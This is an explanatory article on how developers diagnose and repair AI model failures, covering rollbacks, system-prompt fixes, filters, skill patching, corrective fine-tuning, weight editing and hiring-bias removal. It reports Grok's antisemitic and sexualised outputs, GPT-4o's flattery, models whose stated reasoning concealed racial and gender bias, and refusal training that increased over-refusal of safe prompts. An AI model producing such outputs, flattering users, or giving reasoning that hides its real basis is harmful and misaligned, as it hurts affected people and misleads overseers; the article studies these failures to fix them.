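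The type of training may matter too. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including the topic and the general manner of an assistant. An SFT example has no second response to subtract, and the model learns from everything in the response at once. Xiao and Aranguri did not test their method on SFT. But the training stage cannot explain everything, because both the positive control and Concept Influence removed failures that came from SFT data, while physics flattery persisted in preference training.

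Removing examples may also have too little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four small models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and inconsistent effects. When they instead rewrote the responses in those examples to decline the question, the models consistently declined more often, and the effect was larger than that of rewriting random examples. Rewriting the responses to answer the question made the models decline less often.

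This makes the ranking useful for deciding which examples to rewrite, but it does not prove that the original examples caused the behaviour. The rewritten examples could change the model's behaviour even if the originals had not caused it. They can also change its behaviour on prompts where the change is unwanted. When Luo and colleagues rewrote examples to strengthen OLMo 2 7B's refusals, its score on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 when they rewrote random examples. But the targeted rewrites also lowered its score for answering safe prompts that look risky, from 0.52 to 0.25.

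## Fast repairs: rolling back, rewriting instructions and filtering

Finding the training examples behind a failure and retraining the model can take weeks, and users keep encountering the failure in the meantime. A developer who does not yet know the cause still has four quick options.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Cost to legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | About a day for a large chatbot | Every conversation | They lose whatever else the update improved | The old version has the fault too, or the cause lies outside the model |
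| Change the system prompt | Hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Answers to unrelated requests can get worse | The model follows the new instruction only some of the time |
| Block inputs or outputs | Hours for a list of phrases, longer for a new classifier | Whatever the filter recognises | The filter also stops harmless requests | Users reword the request |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Everyone who uses it | They lose the feature | People reach the same model another way |

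### Rolling back

A rollback makes most sense when the failure began with an update. It also brings back any flaws in the earlier version. For example, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too flattering.

The developer also has to know what to roll back. None of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 involved the model's weights, so restoring an older model would not have fixed the problems. In one of them, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 because long pauses made the program look frozen. When users complained that it seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Although the reversal was simple, Anthropic took 34 days to decide on it, restoring the old default on April 7 and presumably making waits longer again.

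### Changing the system prompt

Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A harmful instruction takes effect just as fast. Another of the Claude Code changes was an instruction meant to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests and released the change on April 16.

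While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. On one test, the new line had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%, and Anthropic deleted it on April 20. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. A developer who rewrites a prompt overnight to stop a serious failure has no time for weeks of testing, and will probably discover some side effects later.

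#### Grok in July 2025

Sometimes the instructions cause the failure. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around the model at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt.

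A copy of xAI's full statement, on a page titled *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to:

- speak bluntly, even if that offended "politically correct" people
- adapt its reply to the tone, context and language of each post
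- answer as a person would, in an engaging way and without repeating what the post had already said

According to xAI, these lines made Grok favour engaging replies, even unethical ones, and match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, even when those posts contained hate speech. The second and third lines look harmless. Matching the tone of a post about gardening does no harm, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem.

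xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 pm on July 8, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

xAI gave no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its evidence was. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* describes another possible contributor. On July 6, xAI published a prompt that included the instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. This instruction is not among the three lines that xAI blamed.

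Ablations can also mislead when a developer removes only one line at a time. If either of two lines is enough to produce the failure, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2,048 prompts. A more practical method is to remove all eleven, confirm that the failure stops, and then add them back singly and in pairs, which takes 66 prompts.

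Two months earlier, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide", xAI had promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review, as Engadget reported. But a review of the prompt can miss instructions that other code adds later.

A week later, xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the incident. The company changed the prompt again to stop this.

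### How often instruction patches work

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, studied written corrections of the form "if c, then q", such as "if food is described as bomb, then food is good". A trained component estimated the probability g that the condition c applied to an input, and the system combined two outputs:

g × (output with the patch) + (1 − g) × (original output)

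One to seven patches improved a model about as much as training on up to 100 labelled examples. A simpler method puts the patch in front of the input, much as a system prompt does. In one test where the patch should have made no difference, this method changed 36% of the answers, while the system with the separate component changed none. On real restaurant reviews, the simpler method changed only 1.6% of the answers it should have left alone.

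Newer research applies the same idea to agent skills, which are documents containing instructions for a certain kind of task. *SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired a skill for answering questions about scanned documents. The skill had instructed the agent to return only the requested value, without units. When a document gave a company's turnover as "41,809.82 crores", the agent answered "41,809.82", dropping "crores", which multiplies the amount by ten million.

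Synapse runs the agent on 107 questions with known answers and asks it which instructions it used for each. A second model looks for a common cause of the failures and proposes edits to particular instructions. Synapse then screens each patch:

1. It selects the failures that the patch should fix, some correct answers that the patch should not break, and some borderline cases.
2. It adds every question where the agent reported using the edited instruction or a closely related one, such as a neighbouring step or the condition that says when the instruction applies.
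3. It runs the agent with the patched skill on these questions and compares the answers with the earlier ones.
4. It discards the patch if none of the failures that prompted it is fixed. Of the remaining patches, it ranks those that break nothing first, followed by those that fix more answers than they break.

Synapse then tests up to four patches on a separate set of 53 questions and keeps the best one if it outperforms the current skill on that set.

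In two recorded runs, 19 of 37 patches (51%) fixed at least one of the failures that prompted them. Three of the others raised an answer's similarity to the correct one from 0.720 to 0.885, but an answer needed at least 0.999 to count as correct. A patch could also fix a failure and still make the results worse overall. One patch corrected a page number from "2 OF 2" to "2" and recovered three answers in all, but it broke six others.

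The second screening step can find damage a developer would not think to look for. The patch that kept "crores" also added a comma to an amount written out in words on a receipt, which made a correct answer wrong. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on that question, and Synapse tested the question only because it involved a neighbouring instruction. The patch still did better than the old skill on the separate questions, and Synapse accepted it.

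After at most three accepted patches, the success rate on new document questions rose from 71.9% to 86.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 77.5% to 90.6% for GPT-6 Sol. A simpler version reached 84.2% and 88.0%. It edited the text without analysing how instructions were related, and it screened patches only on failed questions. Most of the gain therefore came from proposing edits and checking them on separate questions.

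These were single questions with reference answers, and few harmful behaviours can be tested that way. The final check is also small, with only 53 answers. If ten of them had a 50% chance of being correct on each run, a patch with no effect would beat the recorded score 41% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Synapse can accept a patch by chance. They also did not measure whether the agent accurately reported which instructions it used.

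#### Repairing a skill after one failed run

*RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single failed run instead of a set of questions. A model lists possible explanations for the failure, writes several patches, and marks which explanations each patch addresses. The explanations begin with equal weights. RESKILL chooses the patch whose explanations have the highest total weight, then runs the task again.

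In one example, an agent that had to cool a mug cooled an egg instead and never picked up the mug. The two explanations for the failure, a wrong object and a missing step, each had a weight of 0.5. An instruction to pick up the mug before cooling it addressed both, so it scored 1. The next run succeeded. When a retest fails, RESKILL uses the new run to revise the explanations and tries again.

RESKILL raised Qwen3 4B's success rate on 274 simulated household tasks from 80.7% to 95.6%, with up to seven retests of each failed task. A simpler method, in which the model writes one patch per round without comparing alternatives, reached 93.8%. Across three small models and two sets of tasks, RESKILL beat the simpler method by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The gap was 11.9 points for one combination of model and tasks and averaged 2.1 points for the other five.

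RESKILL retests only the task that failed and counts it as solved once any retest succeeds. It can therefore get one task working quickly, but it can't show whether a patch is safe to give to every user. Synapse's page-number patch would have passed a check like this, because it fixed the answer it was written for, but it broke six others.

### Filters and withdrawn features

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The simplest filters block exact phrases. In January 2026, The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. People with abnormal results could have concluded that they were healthy.

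A filter based on a list of phrases catches only the wordings that somebody has already thought of. Google removed its AI summaries for the specific phrases that had been flagged but not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Searches such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary until several hours after the story appeared, TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports.

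A classifier can recognise new wordings, but it also blocks harmless requests. Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day, and 300 of them contain a certain failure. A classifier that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would block 270 bad replies and about 10,000 good ones. If the developer knows the trigger, and it appears in only 1% of conversations, running the classifier on those alone would block about 100 good replies. Finding the trigger is therefore worthwhile even when the cause is still unknown.

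Filters that check one output at a time are of little use against a small bias in hiring, because no single recommendation looks wrong.

Withdrawing a feature avoids having to recognise bad outputs, but only if the developer closes every route to it. In January 2026, after Grok had generated undressed images of women and children, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still offered image generation free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X later announced further curbs on Grok's public output. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still produced sexualised images, even when they said the people shown had not consented.

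### When to retrain, and what a stopgap hides

A quick repair can be complete if the cause lies outside the weights. Deleting the added instructions removed what xAI had identified as the cause of Grok's behaviour, so retraining the model would have been pointless. If the cause is in the weights, a new prompt or a filter does not remove it. Retraining is then worth the expense when the failure is severe, when rewording a request gets around the quick repair, when the repair blocks many legitimate requests, or when other products use the same model without it. After rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would change its training methods as well as its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. For a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins, an instruction may be enough until the next model, provided that the developer also corrects the training.

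A stopgap left in place can hide the fault from later tests. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations about medication, and an output filter blocks 95% of those replies. Testers who use the finished product will measure a failure rate of 0.05%. If the next model fails in 4% of these conversations, they will measure 0.2%, which still looks small. Users will face the full 4% failure rate if someone removes the filter or another company builds a product on the model without the filter.

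Something similar happened by accident during the Claude Code episode. A bug introduced on March 26 kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic did not catch it even when testing versions built for outside users. This suppression, the bug's rarity and a second unrelated experiment helped delay the diagnosis by more than a week.

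To avoid this, a developer can test each new model twice, once as users will receive it and once with the stopgap switched off. The developer can also record how many replies a filter blocks, because a rise may mean that the underlying fault is getting worse. When a retrained model passes without the stopgap, the developer can remove the stopgap and restore any legitimate uses it was blocking.

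## Repairing the weights: corrective training and direct editing

When a failure comes from the weights, a lasting repair has to change them. The broadest method is to train the whole model further on corrected examples. A developer can also train only the weights that seem to produce the error, or calculate new values for a few weights without training. A narrower change should disturb less of the model's other behaviour, but it works only if the developer has found the right weights to change.

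### Training on corrected examples

In corrective fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts that trigger the failure, writes the reply the model should have given to each, and trains the model on these replies. A correction should change as little of the original reply as possible, so that the model learns the correction and not a new style. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro correct wrong answers to school maths problems in this way. In one problem, a shopper gets 20% off a $100 trimmer and a $200 leaf blower. The model had taken $20 off each. Gemini changed the second discount to $40, adjusted the total and left the rest alone.

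The developer then mixes the corrections with ordinary examples that the model already handles well, as in AdaTest, because corrections alone do nothing to preserve its other behaviour. Some of these ordinary examples should resemble the trigger but call for the old behaviour. To stop a model from flattering users, for instance, the developer also needs conversations in which the user is right. A few corrections can be enough, as OpenAI showed when it reversed emergent misalignment.

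The same training data can repair one model and damage another. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on corrected maths answers. Qwen3 8B improved from 80% to 88% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73% to 50% on the same test, and from 73% to 38% on a test of multi-step arithmetic. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data might have limited this damage, but Liu and colleagues report no LoRA run with such a mixture.

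### Training only the part linked to the error

RESCUE tries to avoid this damage by changing far fewer weights. Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by matrices, or tables of weights. Each row of a matrix produces one number. RESCUE looks for a small set of rows, called a circuit, that the model answers better without:

1. It freezes the weights and gives every row a switch. It then adjusts the switches to make the corrected answers more likely, while keeping the model's answers likely on questions it already got right. A limit on each matrix stops it from switching off too many rows.
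2. With the chosen rows off, the model writes four answers of its own to each failed question. RESCUE scores their reasoning and final results, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the switches again. This step can find rows that the corrected answers miss, because a model that writes freely may go wrong early and never reach the later steps of the correct solution.
3. It switches rows back on in groups, and leaves a group on if accuracy does not suffer.
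4. It restores all the rows and trains only the selected ones on the corrected answers.

The table shows the results for a mixed set of maths failures.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows selected | 1.40% | 1.49% |
| Accuracy on the repair set: original model | 6.0% | 0% |
| With the selected rows switched off | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| After training the selected rows | 75.5% | 53.5% |
| GSM8K, before and after | 73% → 77% | 80% → 91% |
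| Average of eight other tests, before and after | 62.4% → 61.3% | 66.6% → 66.6% |

The repair set includes the questions used for training, so the large gains on it are weak evidence of improvement on new questions. In a second experiment, on medical questions, Llama's accuracy on the repair set rose from 0% to 81%, but its score on the public test the questions came from stayed at 59%. Qwen's GSM8K score is better evidence of a general improvement. However, LoRA achieved most of the same gain, and each result comes from a single training run. RESCUE's clearest advantage is that it did not damage Llama, whereas LoRA did.

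Liu and colleagues also checked whether the choice of rows matters. They started the search from ten random sets of rows of the same size, for two types of problem per model. Switching off the resulting rows gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE's own choice. But some of the selected rows seem to depend on the wording of the questions. For problems that involve tracking a changing quantity, switching off Qwen's selected rows raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original questions, but only from 17% to 25% after Gemini rephrased them.

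Developers usually discover failures one at a time, so they will have to repair the same model repeatedly. Liu and colleagues repaired each model five times in a row, each time for 100 variants of one type of maths problem. Average accuracy on the five sets, measured with the selected rows switched off, rose from 1.8% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% for Llama. No earlier repair lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy as later ones were made.

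The average score on the eight other tests fell by only 0.4 points for Qwen and 2 for Llama, but scores on some tests fell further. Qwen lost four points on multi-step arithmetic and three on high-school statistics. Llama lost six on multi-step arithmetic, and its score on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, fell from 48% to 42%. Five successful repairs of single problem types did not make Qwen better at school maths in general, and its GSM8K score was 80% both before and after them.

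### Calculating the change directly

Direct editing changes a model's weights using a formula instead of training. It grew out of research on where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose next word should be "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the original activations at one token and layer at a time. Some of the most effective restorations were in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activations at one such location recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks accounted for most of this effect.

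Meng and colleagues therefore treat part of a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle. The block multiplies k by a matrix W to get the value v = Wk, which represents what the model knows about the subject, and adds v to the activations. To change a fact, the editor needs a new matrix W + Δ that returns a new value v* for the same key:

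(W + Δ)k = v*

Writing r for the gap v* − Wk, the smallest change that achieves this is

Δ = r·kᵀ / (k · k)

where r·kᵀ is the table of products of each entry of r with each entry of k. Multiplying Δ by k gives exactly r. For any other key q, the value changes by

Δq = r × (k · q) / (k · k)

The edit leaves the output for q unchanged only if k · q is zero, meaning that the two keys are perpendicular. The more similar the keys are, the more the edit changes that output.

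#### A worked example

Suppose keys and values each have two entries, and a value's entries stand for "in Seattle" and "in Paris". Let W = [2 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), so its value is (2, 0), or Seattle. To move it to Paris, the editor chooses v* = (0, 2). The gap r is (−2, 2), Δ is [−2 0; 2 0], and the new matrix is [0 0; 2 1].

| Subject and key | Original value | After the simple edit | After an edit that protects the market |
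|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Pike Place Market (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (1.6, 0.6) |
| Louvre (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.7, −1.7) |

The simple edit changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris and leaves the Louvre's as Paris. But the key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, resembles the Space Needle's, so the edit changes the market's location to Paris too.

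The last column shows an edit with the added condition that the market's value must not change. Each row of Δ must then be perpendicular to the market's key, which leaves only the direction (0.6, −0.8). The edit still works and the market stays in Seattle, but the Louvre now moves there. Protecting both the market and the Louvre would leave no direction for an edit. Real keys have thousands of entries, so an edit can protect many more facts, but still a limited number.

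#### From one fact to thousands

The method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea, ROME, has a slightly more complicated formula:

Δ = r·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k) · k)

The matrix C summarises which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and dividing by it makes the change smaller along directions that many keys share. ROME finds v* by adjusting the block's output until the model gives the new answer.

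ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts many at once by minimising the total error on old and new keys together:

Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, R holds their gaps, and C₀ summarises the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits, the model GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one after another.

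*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds protection like that in the table's last column. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and restricts every edit to those directions, called the null space. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of facts, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The protection is only approximate, because AlphaEdit treats small components as zero. The share of correct predictions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

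An edit can also change too little. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT has to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". The key represents the subject of the sentence, so a new value for Tim Cook does not change what the model retrieves for Apple.

### Why the early results looked so good

Most of these scores come from tests that made the task much easier than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited a Llama 2 model to correct its wrong answers, making each edit separately. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. Scores on two older sets of questions also fell under the more realistic testing, from 96% to 44% on one and from 97% to 56% on the other, so the new questions cannot explain most of the gap.

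Yang and colleagues found four faults in the usual tests:

- They ask the question in exactly the words used for the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- They feed the model the correct answer token by token and check only whether it predicts each next token. This is called teacher forcing, and it prevents an early mistake from affecting the rest of the answer.
- They cut the answer off at the length of the correct one.
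- They give partial credit for matching tokens.

The cut-off hides some obvious failures. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the required answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the model was allowed to finish its answers.

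Success rates fell to an average of 9.3% across all the methods when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row. Most of that came from a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5% but damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. ROME and MEMIT fell to 0.2% or less on all three models tested. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, MEMIT's later edits overwrote earlier ones, and new edits became less likely to work.

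### What many edits do to a model

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that models did steadily worse on neighbouring facts as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit delays this damage. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main results at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 edits all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance because the test compares two answers. Two of the models had partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, for unclear reasons. AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3, possibly because their layers are built differently.

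General ability also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Even after 2,000 edits, some models wrote incoherent text while their editing scores stayed high. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

A developer who looks only at the editing scores can miss a collapse in the model's general performance. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The edits still appeared to succeed every time, and the standard check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual.

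#### Replies and newer methods

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Mirage*, argues that the field dismissed ordinary fine-tuning too early. Earlier studies trained a model on one fact until it learned that fact, then moved to the next, so each new fact interfered with the previous ones. The researchers instead trained on all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, and chose more carefully which weights to train. They report making 100,000 edits, and editing models with up to 72 billion weights, without loss of general ability. This result weakens the case for special editing formulas when a developer can collect the corrections and train on them together.

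Other researchers still work on making edits one after another. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts. In its published examples, both early and recent edits still work after 20,000 edits, while AlphaEdit and two other methods often lose earlier facts or produce garbled text.

Testing has improved unevenly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) has the model write answers without help and also tests whether it can use an edited fact in reasoning. *HoReN* (2026) also has the model write its own answers, but still fixes their length to match the correct answer.

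### Repairing code models in seconds

Some edits now correct more than single facts. A model that learned an older version of Python may still pass a setting called "loop" to a function that no longer accepts it, which makes the program fail. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Astra, which repairs such failures with a formula.

Astra compares the score of each correct token y with that of its strongest rival p. From the scoring rule w(t) · h, the correct token's lead is

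(w(y) − w(p)) · h

Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds its activity, a, times a fixed list of weights to h. Changing that list by δ changes the lead by about

a × (w(y) − w(p)) · δ

apart from a scaling factor. Astra writes one such equation for every token that fails, using four phrasings of the same request, and solves all of them together. It then checks the model again and repeats the calculation up to ten times. When Gu and colleagues corrected the tokens one by one instead, the success rate fell by 34 percentage points, because each correction disturbed the others.

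Astra was tested on 1,330 programming tasks with three models. For each task, Astra received a description of the changed function and a correct program. The repaired model then had to write the program without the description. Its code passed the tests in 66.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% before the repair and 48.4% for the best alternative. A repair took 2.7 seconds on average. The model was tested on a reworded version of the request used for the repair, so these figures do not measure whether it would use the changed function correctly in other programs.

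Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models, where a measure of similarity to reference programs fell by 0.1% and 2.0%. It fell by 4.1% for the smallest model. Gu and colleagues started every repair from the original weights, so they did not test whether damage builds up over successive repairs.

They also compared the neurons that contributed most to a failure with those that a calculated patch would change most. Of all the neurons in the two groups, only 15% to 20% were in both. The place where a failure arises may therefore be a poor place to repair it, so a developer who has found a cause still has to test where a change works best.

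### Why suppressed behaviour can return

Corrective training can make a bad reply rare without removing the model's ability to produce it. Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with a harmful request or refuse it. If training lowers the log-probability of complying by 7 relative to refusing, the model complies only about 0.1% of the time. If later, unrelated training reverses 4 of that 7, the rate rises to about 5%.

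Later training can undo the repair even when the data contains nothing harmful, because it can change weights that the refusals also depend on. This is especially likely if the data includes no examples of refusing. A test straight after the repair may not reveal how fragile it is, because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% and one with a rate of one in a million can both pass without a single failure.

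Suresh and Hariharan observed something like this when they inserted facts that had nothing to do with safety. They tested Llama 3 8B on XSTest, which combines harmful requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound risky. The model's score held steady for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Its general ability declined at the same time, so the drop may reflect broad damage more than the return of one suppressed behaviour. A developer can guard against both by keeping some of the corrected examples in all later training and repeating the original failure tests after every change to the weights.

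### Which failures suit which method

Direct editing suits a single wrong association with a known right answer, such as an outdated office holder. A developer with thousands of outdated facts is probably better off training on all the corrections together, or supplying them in the prompt. A method like RESCUE suits an error that recurs in many similar problems whose answers a program can check. It also needs enough correctly answered questions to show which behaviour to preserve.

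Flattery and agents' destructive actions usually call for corrective fine-tuning, because the right response depends on the situation. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and deleting a file is sometimes what the user asked for. The training examples therefore have to include cases where the model should agree or delete and cases where it shouldn't. For an agent, they should correct the step where the run went wrong as well as the harmful action.

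Methods for editing wrong facts are poorly suited to biases. ROME, for example, takes its key from the last token of a subject's name, but a hiring bias has no single subject. It may depend on thousands of first names, as well as schools, sports clubs and gaps in employment. An edit for one name would leave the bias linked to the other names in place, and could unpredictably change how the model treats similar names.

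There is also no obvious new value to insert, because the fault is in the difference in decisions between groups, not in any single decision. The developer needs to make decisions depend less on group membership across all applications. They could try training the model on matched applications with the same correct decision, or removing a direction from the activations.

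## Measuring and removing a bias: the case of hiring

A developer measures a hiring bias by comparing decisions that should have been the same. A repair then has to remove the differences between them without making the decisions worse.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two copies of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists sent such pairs to employers long before language models existed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe one experiment in Boston and Chicago in which White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. They ran the same kind of test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each.

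Suppose a model judges n pairs. In b of them it accepts only the applicant with the White-sounding name, and in c only the other. The gap between the two acceptance rates is

gap = (b − c) / n

Pairs in which both applicants get the same decision cancel out. The standard error of the gap also depends mainly on the pairs with different decisions:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points and the standard error 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.4 points. To check whether b and c differ by more than chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which computes

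(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the model had no preference. Here it is 186.

A developer can also work out in advance how many pairs a test needs. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real gap,

n ≈ 7.85 × D / gap²

where D is the share of pairs with different decisions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, D was 5.8%. Revealing a gap of two points would therefore take 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.02², or about 1,140 pairs. Roughly 44 of them would favour one group and 22 the other. That is 2,280 applications. Because this model accepted 91% of applicants, a tester who compared two separate samples would need about 6,400. A less consistent model needs more pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions in 15% of pairs, which raises the number to about 3,000. Halving the gap quadruples it.

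The formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs of names on one résumé provide less information than one pair on each of ten résumés. Gao and colleagues used four pairs per job advertisement, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole advertisements.

### Fair on simple prompts, biased on realistic ones

A model can pass a matched-pair test and still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with a simple prompt that included a résumé, told the model not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview the applicant. They used 111 real information technology résumés and varied the names and pronouns. Four open models (Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Mistral Small 24B) had average race gaps below two points.

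They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as an employer might. With Meta's details, the average race gap rose to 2.1 points for Gemma 2 27B, 3.8 for Gemma 3 27B, 10.3 for Gemma 3 12B and 11.6 for Mistral. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black applicants. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

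Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder of the law, and another forbade both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about neutral hiring. None worked reliably. With Mistral, the race gap ranged from 4 to 15 points depending on the instruction.

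Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning first reduced the average race gap to between 0 and 4 points. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Sonnet 4. When the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the gap was between 5 and 8 points.

Karvonen and Marks did not establish why the instructions failed. They suspected the passages about diversity in Meta's text, but the gaps remained after deleting those passages. An instruction leaves the group signal in the activations, so the result still depends on how the model combines that signal with the rest of the prompt. Developers cannot test every combination of employer, job and wording.

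Reading the model's reasoning did not expose the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For one résumé, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills would transfer from government work, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mostly in government.

### Setting the group direction to a neutral value

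Karvonen and Marks repaired the open models by changing their activations while they ran. They did this separately for race and gender, at every layer:

1. Run the model on artificial texts that signal one group or the other, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each entry by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
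3. Find the neutral value m, halfway between the two groups along that direction: m = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) / 2.
4. For every token of a new application, replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u − m)·u

The product h · u measures how far the activations lie along the group direction. After the edit, it equals m for every applicant. For example, if the two groups average 4 and 2, m is 3. An application at 4.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 1.8 moves up by 1.2. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. Setting the value to zero instead would move the activations to a point typical of neither group. When Karvonen and Marks tried that, it severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

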